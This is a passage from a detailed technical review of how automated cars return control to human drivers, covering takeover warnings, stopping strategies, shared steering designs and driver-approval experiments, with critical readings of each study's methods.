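A designer can't change the driver's age or the traffic but can change the request, including how many senses it reaches. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues summarise, people watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual signal alone and 1.97 seconds when a sound accompanied it. Adding vibration reduced this only to 1.95 seconds. The sound is worth including because a car at 50 km/h covers about 6 metres in the 0.45 seconds saved, but this gain is small compared with the differences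 between people, which were typically about a second.

Combining signals may matter more for drivers who would otherwise notice nothing. Gomaa and colleagues showed their warnings in the driver's line of sight on the simulated windscreen or on a tablet low down beside the steering wheel. They then split participants into two groups by where they looked. The group that watched the road less missed 14 requests, 12 of them on the tablet, while the other group missed four. The participants who most needed a warning were therefore the most likely to miss it on the tablet.

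Takeover requests can also come in stages. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) describes an experiment in which 32 people approached motorway exits in a simulator. Some received a single request, while others received information, then a warning, then a command. With staged requests, drivers looked at the road and took over sooner, trusted the car more and reported less mental effort. Women and drivers who waited for the final command before acting gained the most. But motorway exits are predictable minutes ahead. In the city, staging suits mapped trouble spots much better than new obstacles, such as a van that stopped thirty seconds ago.

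The car might also explain why it handed back control. Matsuo and colleagues divided 45 people into three groups and tested them in a simulator, on a highway with fog and curves, at 80 km/h and with ten seconds' notice of each takeover. One group heard only "Take over!" The second also heard the cause, such as a sharp curve. The third heard the cause too, and after they switched the automation back on, the car explained why it had been unable to continue, for instance because it can't recognise lanes on a curve with a radius below 230 metres. The car then approached a sharp curve and deliberately gave no takeover request. Only one of the 15 people who had heard explanations crashed, compared with six in the group told only the cause and seven in the group told neither. Twelve of the 15 took over before the automation switched itself off, compared with four or five in each of the other groups.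 In a test of what the car could and couldn't do, the median score out of 13 was 13 for the group given explanations, 12 for the group told only the cause and 9 for the group told neither. The groups did not differ in workload.

Drivers who were told the cause at the moment of the request did not take over significantly earlier when the request failed. The explanation afterwards seems to have made the difference, by teaching people to recognise the car's limits themselves. That worked for curves and fog, which have thresholds a driver can learn. It is less clear what a car could teach her about the van. The explanation "I couldn't tell whether the oncoming driver would wait" is true, but it won't help her recognise the next driver who is hard to read.

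How the driver takes control also matters. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, compared pressing a pedal, turning the wheel and pressing a button. They tested 30 drivers on a simulated motorway, with five seconds to take over. Pedals were generally fastest and safest. The button was slowest and left the shortest time to collision, presumably because pressing it neither brakes nor steers the car. Each driver faced the emergency only once, so the emergency results for each method come from only ten people.

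### Ten seconds on a city street

Drivers need time to respond to even the best request to take over. A UN regulation requires ten seconds' notice, which is often enough for a driver who has been doing something undemanding, according to *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025). Drivers may need longer in city traffic, when an obstacle appears suddenly, or after an absorbing activity, and nobody has established a threshold that is safe for everyone.

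Distances show how hard it is to provide even ten seconds in a city. The last column of the table assumes braking at 3 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

| Speed | Distance covered in 2.72 s (average takeover time) | Distance covered in 10 s | Braking to a stop at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 38 m | 139 m | 4.6 s, 32 m |
| 30 km/h | 23 m | 83 m | 2.8 s, 12 m |

To give the driver ten seconds' notice at 50 km/h, the car has to identify a difficulty 139 metres ahead. Du and colleagues assumed a sensor range of 100 metres, and the useful view is often much shorter in a street with bends, parked lorries and side roads. The car can give ten seconds' notice of a street marked on its map, but a cyclist who pulls out 30 metres ahead leaves 2.2 seconds. The average driver would not have touched the brake by then, so the car has to respond to the cyclist by itself.

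The car could instead brake to a stop, as the last column shows. Braking time is the speed divided by the deceleration, and braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. From 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the car stops in 32 metres, less than the 38 metres it would cover at constant speed while waiting for an average driver's first action. At 30 km/h, it stops in about half the distance it would cover while waiting. So if the car sees the van early enough to hand over while moving, it can also stop in time, ignoring the fraction of a second it needs to detect the van.

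The usual definition of a time budget assumes that the car continues at its present speed until it reaches the hazard, so it does not account for the car slowing down or stopping. A car 100 metres from the hazard has 7.2 seconds at 50 km/h and 12 seconds at 30 km/h. If it stops at a safe distance, the time budget lasts as long as the car can safely stay there.

### Stopping before the handover

Handing over control while the car is stopped removes much of the worry about slow reactions, because the driver isn't about to crash. If she needs 30 seconds to understand the street, the delay is inconvenient but not dangerous in itself.

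The driver still has to make a good decision. She may pull out without noticing a cyclist, and impatient people queuing behind her may hurry her into it. The experiments on moving cars are little help in estimating how often this would happen, because they measure how quickly people regain control of a car already travelling at speed. Here the driver starts from rest, and the hard part is judging what other people will do.

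When the car stops to wait for its driver, it delays the traffic behind it. Suppose the street carries 600 cars an hour in her direction, one every six seconds. If her car waits 30 seconds for her, five cars will be queuing behind it. The automation doesn't cause some of that delay, since a human driver would often have had to wait behind the van too. But the car might stop in places where she would have rolled slowly through a gap, and at a busy spot this could happen many times a day.

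The more serious danger is that someone runs into the back of the car, as human drivers did in most of the 2015 crashes. The risk here depends on how hard the car brakes. If the automated car brakes from 50 km/h at 3 m/s², a driver following one second behind who reacts after 1.5 seconds can stop safely by braking at about 3.8 m/s², which is not difficult. A driver who looks at his phone for 3 seconds has only about 4 metres left when he looks up, and hits the car. If the automated car brakes at 2 m/s² instead, the same distracted driver has about 20 metres and can still stop, though he has to brake hard. The gentler stop needs 48 metres rather than 32. A car that can detect problems further ahead, or that starts slowing down before it has confirmed that it needs help, can brake more gently, which makes the stop safer for the people behind it.

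It also matters where the car stops. If it pulls up right behind the van, the driver can't see past it. If it stops on a pedestrian crossing, on tram tracks or in the middle of a junction, it creates a new obstacle. The designer has to choose a stopping place before the difficult stretch, which works for the van and for many narrow streets but works badly for merges. A car that stops at the end of a slip road leaves its driver to join fast traffic from a standstill, which may be harder than the task the automation handed back. For merges, the designer can either have the car request a takeover earlier, while it is still moving, or use automation that can merge without the driver.

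### When nobody takes over

Sometimes the driver doesn't respond, perhaps because she is asleep or ill or has missed the request. Participants in the experiment with the two displays missed 18 requests, even though they knew that requests would come. When the driver doesn't respond, the car has to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which usually means slowing to a stop.

Hua and colleagues reported in August 2025 on how the Level 3 cars then on the market hand control back to the driver. When a Mercedes-Benz needs the driver to take over, it shows a message, lights the steering wheel red, tightens the driver's seat belt and sounds a chime. If the driver doesn't respond within ten seconds, the car switches on its hazard lights, stops in its lane and contacts the emergency services. BMW's system also stops the car in its lane. Honda's can change to the outermost lane or pull onto the shoulder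 if the road has one. All three systems are for slow traffic on motorways or similar divided roads, at no more than 50 or 60 km/h.

When a car stops before handing over, its minimal risk manoeuvre in a city hardly differs from an ordinary handover. The car has already stopped behind the van, so if the woman does nothing, it stays there and turns on its hazard lights. The car doesn't give control to a driver who is unable to take it, which at least settles a question the 2023 restatement left open.

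A stationary car is safer than a moving car that nobody is driving, but it isn't harmless. On a motorway, other traffic can usually go round a car that has stopped in its lane. A narrow street with cars parked along both sides has no shoulder or second lane, so a stopped car blocks the street until someone drives it away.

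## Driver and automation steering at the same time

An automated car that stops before returning control gives the driver time to think but blocks the street. If the car keeps moving, she may not have enough time to take over the whole driving task. Shared control avoids this sudden switch because the driver is already steering with the automation when the street becomes difficult.

### Tight rein and loose rein

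In 2003, the engineer Frank Flemisch and colleagues at NASA proposed the horse as a model for automated vehicles. A rider can hold the reins tightly to direct the horse closely, or loosely to let it find its own way. Even with loose reins, the rider feels what the horse is doing and can intervene quickly. Flemisch and others later developed this comparison into a design called H-mode.

*Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes* (Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues) describes an H-mode prototype with three modes. In tight rein, the driver steers and accelerates, and the automation adds only light forces to help the driver stay on course. In loose rein, the automation keeps the car on its path, and the driver nudges the controls to adjust the path or choose another manoeuvre, for instance by steering left to change lanes. In secured rein, the driver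 can let go of the controls and do something else, but only on a suitable road, such as one certified to have no unexpected roadworks.

The driver can change mode by changing her grip on the control, where sensors measure how firmly she is holding it. Squeezing selects tight rein, relaxing selects loose rein, and letting go selects secured rein where the road allows it. The idea is that people naturally use more force when they want more influence. On the narrow street, the woman might tighten her grip as she approached the van and steer past it herself, while the automation pushed her gently away from the parked cars.

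The prototype also checks whether the driver can take control before giving it to her. If she presses the button for tight rein with her hands off the control, the car warns her and stays in its current mode. This is a simple version of the 2023 proposal's condition about the driver's ability. If she is heading for an obstacle and does nothing, the control ticks twice, then vibrates and pushes back harder and harder until the automation drives alone and brakes or steers around the obstacle.

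Twenty people aged 19 to 34 tried the prototype on a three-lane highway in a simulator, using a side-stick instead of a steering wheel. They found loose rein the most comfortable, at 6.1 out of 7. They felt safer in it than in tight rein and enjoyed being more involved than in secured rein. Most said they knew which mode they were in, with an average of 5.35 out of 7, but the answers varied so widely that some participants must have been unsure. That is worrying because a driver who mistakes tight rein for loose rein may wait for the car to steer itself. Because the evaluation relied on opinions, it doesn't show whether people drove more safely with H-mode.

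### Averaging two steering angles

The simplest way to combine two steering inputs is to take a weighted average, which engineers call blending:

steering = *α* × human input + (1 − *α*) × automation input

Here *α* is the driver's share of control, from 0, where the automation steers alone, to 1, where the driver does. Blending suits cars with steer-by-wire, in which the steering wheel sends an electronic signal instead of turning the front wheels through a mechanical link.

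Blending works well when the two inputs are similar. If the driver steers 4° left and the automation 6° left, the car steers 5° left, and nobody minds. But suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead, and the driver steers 5° left around it while the automation steers 5° right. With equal weights,

0.5 × 5° left + 0.5 × 5° right = 0°

and the car drives straight into the obstacle. Giving the driver 70 per cent of the control helps less than one might expect, because the car then steers only 2° left, which may not be enough to miss it. Either plan would have been safe by itself.

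The same problem arises at junctions. *Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations*, by Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues, gives the example of a driver and an automation that choose opposite turns when both are possible. The designer must ensure that the car turns left or right instead of going straight ahead.

Altendorf and colleagues' solution is arbitration, a quick negotiation between driver and automation that settles on one manoeuvre before either one's steering takes effect. The software adds up how strongly the two support each option and picks the one with the highest total. The automation then plans a path for that manoeuvre, and the two can share the steering along it. If there is no time to negotiate, the software decides by itself. Altendorf and colleagues implemented arbitration in a driving simulator, but the junction example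 only illustrates the problem and does not describe an experiment.

Blending can also go wrong when the automation misjudges what the driver is trying to do. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) points out that many blending methods predict the person's goal and give the automation more weight as confidence in the prediction rises. A confident but wrong prediction therefore takes control away from the person. The paper proposes a mathematical model in which only one party has control at any moment, and both weigh the benefits of switching against the drawbacks. This prevents bad averages of the two parties' inputs, but it brings back the switch that shared control was supposed to avoid.

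### Feeling the automation's plan through the wheel

Haptic shared control leaves the driver's hands and a motor to settle the angle of the steering wheel between them. In its simplest form, the motor pulls the wheel toward the automation's target angle with a torque, or turning force, proportional to the difference:

torque = *k* × (target angle − actual angle)

The constant *k* is the stiffness of the guidance. If *k* is 0.2 newton metres (N m) per degree, a driver who holds the wheel 10° away from the target has to resist 2 N m. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that takes a force of about 10.5 newtons at the rim, slightly more than the weight of a litre of water. She would notice it but could hold the wheel there without much trouble.

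This has two advantages over blending. The car goes where the steering wheel points, so a driver who wants to steer further left can push against the automation's resistance until she gets there. She can also feel from the resistance that the automation has a different plan, perhaps because of something she has missed, whereas a blended system can override her steering without her feeling anything.

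It is hard to choose how stiffly the automation should hold the wheel at its intended angle. At a stiffness of 0.02 N m per degree, a driver who turns the wheel 10° away from that angle feels a pull of only 0.2 N m, which she may not notice. At 1 N m per degree, the pull is 10 N m, and she would have to overcome it to avoid something that the sensors had missed.

This choice is harder in the city because steering angles are much larger. With a typical steering ratio of 16 to 1, turning the front wheels by 5° means turning the steering wheel by 80°. If the driver steers the front wheels 5° left around an obstacle and the automation's target is 5° right, she is holding the steering wheel 160° from the target. At 0.2 N m per degree, the formula gives 32 N m, like a 17 kg weight hanging from the rim. A designer would therefore have to cap the torque or make the guidance much softer at low speed.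 Either change makes it harder for the driver to feel how far her plan differs from the automation's.

### How much control each should have

A driver who has just looked up from a book needs more help than one who has been steering for a minute, so engineers have looked for ways to vary the driver's share of steering control during the drive instead of keeping it fixed.

The obvious way to return control is to increase the driver's share with time. In a linear transition lasting five seconds, the driver has 20 per cent of the control after one second, 40 per cent after two, and all of it after five. An S-shaped transition changes the share more slowly at the start and end. Both follow the same schedule for every driver, including one who is still trying to work out what is happening.

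*An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi, 2025) makes the driver's share of control depend on how well the car is following its planned path. It treats the driver and the automation as two players in a game, both applying torque to the same steering wheel. Each player tries to minimize a weighted sum of path deviations and steering effort. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The framework shifts control by changing the weight each player gives to path deviations. As the automation's weight falls, it corrects less and leaves more to the driver.

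During the transition, their adaptive rule sets the driver's share at

*α* = 1 − min(0.5 + *k*₁ × distance from the path + *k*₂ × heading error, 1)

where the distance and the heading error both count as positive numbers. A driver who is exactly on the path has half the control, and her share shrinks as the car strays. The formula never gives her more than half, so when the transition ends, her share jumps to 100 per cent. Elapsed time only determines when the transition starts and stops.

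This rule assumes that the planned path is right and that a driver who leaves it is making a mistake. On the narrow street, the path may be wrong and the driver right to leave it. Suppose *k*₁ is 0.5 per metre (an invented value) and the woman swerves one metre off the path because she has seen a cyclist start to wobble. Her share falls to zero just when her judgement is most useful. If a car returns control because its planning has failed, its plan is not a valid standard for judging the driver's steering.

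Shehmar and colleagues tested their rule on mathematical models of drivers, not on people taking over. They built a model of each of ten licensed drivers from recordings of them steering manually along a set path in a simulator, then simulated handovers to these models during standard lane-change manoeuvres at 120 km/h. In a double lane change, an equal split of control reduced the total error by 10.64 per cent compared with an instant switch, and the adaptive rule had the lowest error. For one modelled driver in a single lane change, the adaptive rule also roughly halved the range of steering inputs. But the error score includes deviation from the path. The adaptive rule ought to do well on that score, because it brings in the automation whenever the deviation grows, and the simulated automation was never wrong about the path.

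Another approach bases the division of control on the driver's attention. *A Human-Oriented Cooperative Driving Approach* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses the blending formula and sets the weights through reinforcement learning, in which a computer program tries different settings and receives a score for each. The score falls when the car leaves its path, moves jerkily or crashes. It also falls for conflict, which consists of the gap between the driver's steering and the car's, and the gap between the automation's share of control and a number representing the driver's state.

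After training, the program gave the automation about 20 per cent of the control when the driver was concentrating, 50 per cent when she was in a normal state and 80 per cent when she was distracted. These shares match the simple fixed scheme that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, and the second part of the conflict score pushes the program toward a share that matches the driver's state. Unlike the fixed scheme, the trained program also adjusts the share from moment to moment. When the car entered a bend, the automation's share first fell so that the driver could begin the turn, then rose to help her complete it.

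The approach also tries to keep the car from following a bad average of the two steering inputs. When the driver signals a lane change, for example with the indicator, the automation checks whether it is safe. If it is, the automation plans a matching path so that both steer toward the same place. Otherwise, it plans a different path and increases its share of the steering. In one demonstration at 60 km/h, a driver tried to overtake on the left without noticing a hazard there, and the car went round on the right instead. That is the right outcome if the automation understood the scene better than the driver did, but on the narrow street the driver takes part because she may understand it better.

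Wang and colleagues trained the program with a simulated driver, whose reactions were delayed by 0.2 seconds when concentrating and 0.5 seconds when distracted. Even the longer delay is far shorter than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The researchers then compared their approach with manual driving and two other ways of sharing control, using seven volunteers with an average age of 24, who steered while the car controlled its own speed. Conflict, measured as the gap between the driver's steering and the car's, was less than half as high as with either of the other shared designs, but the program had been trained to reduce that gap. All seven volunteers kept closest to their path with the new approach. They were all in a normal state, so the comparison doesn't show how well the approach protects a distracted driver.

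In another of their demonstrations, the automation failed about 40 metres before an obstacle, and the car gave the driver full control. At 60 km/h, a car covers 40 metres in 2.4 seconds, which is less than the average takeover time, but the driver avoided the obstacle because they were already steering. The car's path became slightly less steady after the automation failed. One demonstration can't show how often drivers would succeed, but it does show why it might matter that the driver is already steering.

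### A motorcyclist the car doesn't detect

The best test of that advantage comes from Delft University of Technology, where George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared haptic shared control with traded control when the automation failed without warning. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, they mainly wanted to find ways to measure whether drivers feel in control and responsible, but their experiment also shows how the two designs affect driving.

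Twenty-four drivers aged 23 to 36 wore virtual-reality headsets and held a motorized steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car drove at a constant 50 km/h along a two-way rural road and overtook slower vehicles by moving into the oncoming lane. Each drive lasted about 103 seconds. After one manual drive, each driver did four drives with shared control and four with traded control, in random order.

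In each of these eight drives, the car at some point steered toward a motorcyclist as if it hadn't detected him. It gave no alert and would have hit him if the driver had done nothing. The researchers had told participants that the automation was still in development and that they must intervene when it behaved unsafely.

Under traded control, the automation stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 N m of torque, about what a small apple would produce if hung from the side of an ordinary steering wheel. It gradually took over again once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second.

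The table shows each difference between the two designs in standard deviations, a measure of how much the results typically varied. The last column is the probability of finding a difference at least that large by chance if the designs were equivalent.

| Measure | Shared compared with traded control | Size of difference | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter | 1.33 | Below 0.001 |
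| Shortest time to collision | Longer | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Strongest torque applied by the driver | Lower | 0.57 | Below 0.001 |
| Number of interventions | Higher | 1.37 | Below 0.001 |
| Conflict between steering torques | No clear difference | 0.10 | 0.42 |

Drivers using shared control reacted sooner, pushed less hard and kept further from a collision than those using traded control. The reaction-time result, which looks the most impressive, is hard to interpret because the researchers had to detect reactions differently in the two designs. A reaction began when the driver's torque opposed the automation's under shared control, but when the division of control changed under traded control. Interventions were also defined differently, so the differences in both reaction time and interventions may come partly from how they were measured.

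The time to collision is better evidence because its definition was the same for both designs. It is also the result that matters most to the motorcyclist. But the difference was modest, and the researchers made eight such comparisons. If the designs were equivalent and the comparisons independent, at least one of the eight would reach a probability of 0.03 or lower about one time in five. The finding is plausible and worth repeating with more drivers, but it isn't yet strong enough to base a car's design on.

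George and colleagues expected shared control to reduce conflict but found no reduction. The more drivers' steering opposed the automation's, the less they agreed that the car had understood their intentions. The car could not have understood them, because it was following a path that the researchers had recorded in advance. Drivers may therefore feel understood simply because the wheel offers little resistance, which is a reason not to use that feeling as evidence that a system is responding to them.

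That was the only one of 15 predicted links between driving and feelings that the data confirmed. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted later felt more in control. This may be because a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which feels more like being in charge. If so, drivers' reports of being in control would be a poor guide to how safely they were driving.

Participants rated shared control higher than traded control for cooperation, safety, trust and control, although the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. In written answers, they welcomed gentle forces that matched what they were trying to do and disliked strong ones that opposed it. Some said traded control switched abruptly and made them readjust. Participants felt highly responsible under both designs. One felt less responsible under traded control because their hands weren't doing anything, and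 another felt less responsible under shared control because the wheel had forced them into certain moves.

The experiment provides limited evidence about returning control to a driver. The drivers had no pedals, so they couldn't brake for the motorcyclist. The automation was simple, and George and colleagues say that neither version represents the state of the art. The traded version gave no takeover requests, so the experiment provides little evidence about a car that detects its own limits and alerts the driver ten seconds ahead. Each automated drive lasted less than two minutes and included a failure, which gave participants more reason to stay alert than a commuter has.

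### The case for each design

David Abbink, who co-authored the Delft experiment, had already spent ten years debating the choice between shared and traded control with Joost de Winter and Bastiaan Petermeijer in front of students. Those debates led to their article *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (*Ergonomics*, 2023), which begins with six pitfalls of automation. Drivers can lose track of the traffic or of what mode the car is in, lose their skills, have too little to do and then suddenly too much, change how they drive because the automation is there, rely on it too heavily, or refuse to use it. One author then argues that haptic shared control may remedy these problems, and another replies that traded control is the more promising way to make roads safer.

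Under shared control, the driver steers all the time, so she feels the automation begin to turn the wrong way and can correct a small error before it grows. She also doesn't have to readjust to driving. Under traded control, where the driver and the automation take turns steering, she may notice the same error only when she sees where the car is going.

The case for trading control rather than sharing it is that a driver who shares control has to keep steering, so she can't read or rest. If the automation steers better than she does, her input may make the steering worse, and if it doesn't, she has to work against a motor. Traded control makes it clear who is steering, as long as the driver knows which mode the car is in. It can also remove human error from the easy driving that makes up most of a journey.

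An experiment can favour the driver or the automation depending on which one makes the mistake. George and colleagues programmed the automation to fail, so the driver was always right to resist it. In several of the demonstrations by Wang and colleagues, the automation corrected the driver's mistake. A fair comparison would include both kinds of error in roughly the proportions that occur on real roads, but nobody knows those proportions for city traffic. George and colleagues call for experiments in which the automation outperforms the human, for instance by detecting a vehicle in the blind spot.

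De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink's compromise is that traded control works better in simple environments and shared control in moderately complex ones. That fits motorways and perhaps the Delft overtaking task, but a busy city junction is more than moderately complex. There, the automation may contribute so little that the driver would do better to steer alone.

### From rural roads to city junctions

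None of these experiments tested shared control at a city junction with pedestrians and cyclists. The benefit of already having hands on the wheel is the result most likely to carry over, because sensors can miss a cyclist in a city just as they can miss a motorcyclist on a rural road. Even this is uncertain, since a city driver would usually brake as well as steer, and participants in the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by George and colleagues could not control their speed.

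At a junction, conflicts between the driver and the automation are often about speed. Suppose the driver judges that an oncoming car will wait and wants to cross at 20 km/h, while the automation plans to remain stopped. Blending the two speeds equally gives 10 km/h. If the car has to cover 12 metres to get clear, it spends 4.3 seconds in the path of the oncoming traffic instead of 2.2. Crossing at 20 km/h and waiting might both have been safe, but crossing slowly is worse than either and also confuses the oncoming driver.

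A haptic pedal could push back against the driver's foot instead of averaging her input with the car's, and H-mode was designed with such pedals in mind. But guidance needs a target, and a car that requests human help because its planner has found no acceptable path has no steering angle or speed to guide her toward. It can only push her away from things it has detected, such as parked cars and the cyclist beside her. This might be very useful on the narrow street, where the woman can predict the oncoming driver's actions better than the car can, while the car's sensors may have a better view of what is next to its rear wheel.

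Shared control also doesn't help until the driver is ready to steer. A driver who has been reading first needs time to take in the street. Gradually increasing her share of control eases the last part of the handover, but until then the automation has to drive competently in the traffic that was too difficult for it. To avoid this, she would have to keep her hands on the wheel and her eyes on the road from the moment the car entered the city, which in practice makes it a Level 2 car.

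## Asking the driver for a decision while the car keeps driving

Marcel Walch and colleagues at Ulm University in Germany developed a design in which the car keeps steering, braking and accelerating while the driver judges the situation, approves a manoeuvre or chooses between several. Unlike shared control, this design leaves the driver's hands free.

Walch, Sieber and colleagues pointed out in *Towards Cooperative Driving* (2016) that an automated car that gets stuck may lack only one piece of information. If another car is standing in its lane on a country road, the automated car's sensors detect an object that isn't moving, but a person can see whether that car has crashed, broken down or parked badly. Returning the whole driving task to the driver is an elaborate way to get this information, and it would annoy drivers if it happened often.

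When the software in this design reaches a limit or is uncertain, the car alerts the driver, explains the problem and looks for manoeuvres it could carry out. It displays any it finds and carries out the one she selects. If it finds none, or she doesn't select one, it issues a takeover request. If she doesn't respond to that, it stops.

The 2023 proposal would return operational control to the driver when coordination is difficult. In the Ulm design, the automation keeps operational control in those situations and the driver makes a tactical decision. She takes the wheel only as a fallback.

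Because the car keeps steering, the driver can't swerve too hard in a hurry. But she still has to understand the scene, which is the part of a takeover that takes longer in busy traffic. The design also needs more capable software than the 2023 proposal does. The software has to detect when it can't proceed alone, find at least one workable manoeuvre, and carry it out among people whose behaviour it couldn't predict. If the planner finds no acceptable path, the car has no manoeuvre to offer the driver and must return the wheel to her.

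Walch and colleagues also suggested that the driver could watch for oncoming traffic where the sensors can't detect it, or approve a small breach of the rules, such as going slightly over the limit to keep up with other cars. Nyholm and Smids' objection to building illegal driving into a product still applies when the driver approves the breach, because the manufacturer would have designed a car that offers to speed.

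### Four requirements for working together

Walch and colleagues later identified four requirements for cooperation between a driver and a car. *How to Design Human-Vehicle Cooperation for Automated Driving* (2024), a review of 50 papers, lists them as mutual predictability, directability, a shared representation of the situation, and calibrated trust. All four matter when the woman's car has stopped behind the delivery van and offers to pass it after the next oncoming car.

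The driver needs to see what her car has detected, so the display marks the van, the oncoming car and the two cyclists. If it marked only one cyclist, she would know that her car had not detected the other.

Mutual predictability means that the driver and the software can each predict what the other will do. The display shows the driver the path the car will take and when it will pull out. The software has to estimate how long the driver will take to answer, because the gap in traffic may have closed by then.

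The car is directable if the driver can change what it does. She might tell it to let a second oncoming car through, or cancel the manoeuvre as the car begins to pull out.

Her trust is calibrated if she relies on the automation only as far as its abilities justify. She can trust it to keep a safe distance from the van, a distance its sensors measure well, but she should watch the cyclists herself because the car's poor predictions about them triggered the request for help.

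### The Ulm experiments

In the 2016 experiment, 32 people, most of them students, sat in a driving simulator and watched film trailers while the car drove itself along a rural road at 80 km/h. In each of 12 trials, the car came upon a broken-down car just past a turning. It alerted the participants 200 metres ahead and slowed to 40 km/h. It then offered to take the turning or, in some trials, to pass the broken-down car. Participants could also choose to take over. In four of the trials, traffic rules prohibited everything the car offered, so the right answer was to take over.

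Participants accepted an offer in 238 of the 256 trials where it was feasible, and 26 of the 32 participants said they preferred this to driving manually. But they also accepted an offer in 19 of the 128 trials where it was not feasible. Ten people made this mistake, and three of them said they had trouble interpreting the road sign showing that the turning was closed. Fourteen participants said they had assessed the situation before choosing, but the researchers didn't measure where participants looked.

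The drivers took 10 to 11 seconds to answer, partly because some listened to the whole spoken message first. With a four-second alert, that took 14 to 15 of the 18 seconds available. A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 200 metres in that time. So a car that asks its driver for a decision in the city will usually have to slow down or stop first, much as it would before a handover.

In *Click or Hold*, Walch, Mühl and colleagues (2018) studied overtaking on rural roads. Their simulated car, limited to 100 km/h, caught up with a car driving at 70 km/h that blocked its sensors' view of oncoming traffic. The driver checked the road and approved the manoeuvre on a touchscreen, either by clicking a button once or by holding it down until the car had changed lanes. The sensors then had a clear view ahead, and the automation finished overtaking by itself.

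Sixteen people tried both methods and rated clicking 91.6 and holding 84.5 on a standard 100-point usability scale. With either method, 14 would not have preferred to overtake manually. However, in the trials behind these ratings, no car was ever coming when the prompt appeared, so it was always safe to approve immediately.

The following year, *Cooperative Overtaking* (Walch, Woide and colleagues, 2019) tested how people responded when a car was coming. The 32 participants did a memory task on the touchscreen between prompts. In the first 12 trials, there was no oncoming traffic at the moment of the prompt, and participants approved after an average of 2.5 seconds. In the 13th, without warning, another car was approaching at 100 km/h from 246 metres away. Their own car was doing 70 km/h, so the two would meet in about five seconds.

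| What happened in the last trial | Clicking (16 people) | Holding (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver waited until the oncoming car had passed | 4 | 4 |
| Driver approved too early but cancelled without the automation's help | 1 | 3 |
| Automation had to cancel once | 5 | 8 |
| Automation had to cancel twice | 6 | 1 |

Three-quarters of the drivers approved an overtake into oncoming traffic, and in 20 of the 32 trials the automation had to stop them. These figures don't predict how often drivers would do this on real roads. Walch and colleagues made their car follow only 18 metres behind the slower one to limit the drivers' view and provoke mistakes. Some participants may also have pressed the button repeatedly because they knew the automation would prevent a collision. One said she had tried approving and cancelling just to get a better look.

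Holding the button seemed to help drivers correct themselves. Drivers who held it typically cancelled 0.12 seconds after approving, when they were further from the oncoming car than drivers who had to click again, who typically took 2.04 seconds. This comparison rests on only eight cancellations, and 0.12 seconds is faster than people normally react to something they see. The researchers had already discarded four cancellations made about 0.15 seconds after approval as probable touchscreen faults, because no car was coming. Some of the cancellations they kept may have been faults too.

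In *Should I stay or Should I go?*, another Ulm team (Pichen, Figalová and Baumann, 2022) built a "Sneak Peek" function that let the driver move the automated car sideways within its lane to see past a slow van. Each of 27 people approached a van 18 times on a simulated rural road, nine times with a touchscreen and nine with the steering wheel and indicator. They used the function in 83 per cent of trials, and less often when the van was on the right of its lane and blocked less of the view.

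Drivers approved overtaking after 6.9 seconds on average with the wheel and 14.3 seconds with the touchscreen. While deciding, they kept their eyes on the oncoming road 97 per cent of the time with the wheel and 77 per cent with the touchscreen. That is a good reason to use controls that drivers can operate without looking.

Drivers accepted 97.7 per cent of the offers to overtake, or about 475, and five of these overtakes ended in a collision or forced an oncoming vehicle to slow down. Pichen and colleagues say that wrong decisions were rare, but a rate of about one in a hundred would be alarming on a real road.

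### City scenes and other kinds of input

All four Ulm experiments used simulated rural roads, where the main unknown was whether a car was coming. A driver with a clear view can find that out by looking. On the narrow street, the woman can already see the oncoming driver but has to judge what he will do.

*Strong Together* (2020) describes a simulator experiment in which 24 people rode through a town. In one situation, a pedestrian stood beside a crossing but didn't intend to cross. In another, the car had to turn left through oncoming traffic. Participants could leave everything to the automation, take over, press a "Go" or "Stop" button, or use a longer dialogue that explained the problem. The car didn't prompt them to help, so they decided when to step in.

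The drive took 139 seconds with the simple buttons, 140 with a takeover, 152 with the dialogue and 185 with full automation. The buttons therefore saved about as much time as manual driving, without anyone having to steer. But the researchers had programmed the automated car to wait 30 seconds at the crossing, so any sensible intervention would have saved time. The experiment shows that people can speed up an overcautious car. It can't show how often they would send one into danger, because the pedestrian never crossed and the software prevented turns through gaps that were too small.

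The 2024 review describes another city experiment, by Peintner and colleagues, in which a simulated car approached a pedestrian whose intentions were unclear. A display on the windscreen showed the software's confidence in what it had detected. The driver used buttons on the steering wheel to choose between stopping and driving on. If she chose neither, the car made an emergency stop.

Researchers have also tried other ways for drivers to contribute. In Conduct-by-Wire, the driver directs the car throughout the journey by picking manoeuvres from a list. Other designs let the driver start a manoeuvre by moving the steering wheel, much as in H-mode's loose rein. In a system by Wang and colleagues, the driver uses gaze and speech to tell the car how another road user is likely to behave, and the software takes this into account when planning. This seems to suit coordination-difficult situations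 best, because it directly uses the driver's judgement of other people. On the narrow street, the woman could tell the car that the oncoming driver will wait and leave it to plan the rest.

The time available limits which of these methods can work. *How to Design Human-Vehicle Cooperation for Automated Driving* points out that a driver can help the car interpret a scene only if enough time remains to plan and act afterwards. If the car is a few seconds from an obstacle, the driver can help only by steering or braking.

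The review also found that many designs began with what was technically possible rather than with a real traffic problem. This may be why the research covers touchscreens much more than junctions.

### BMW's accelerator press

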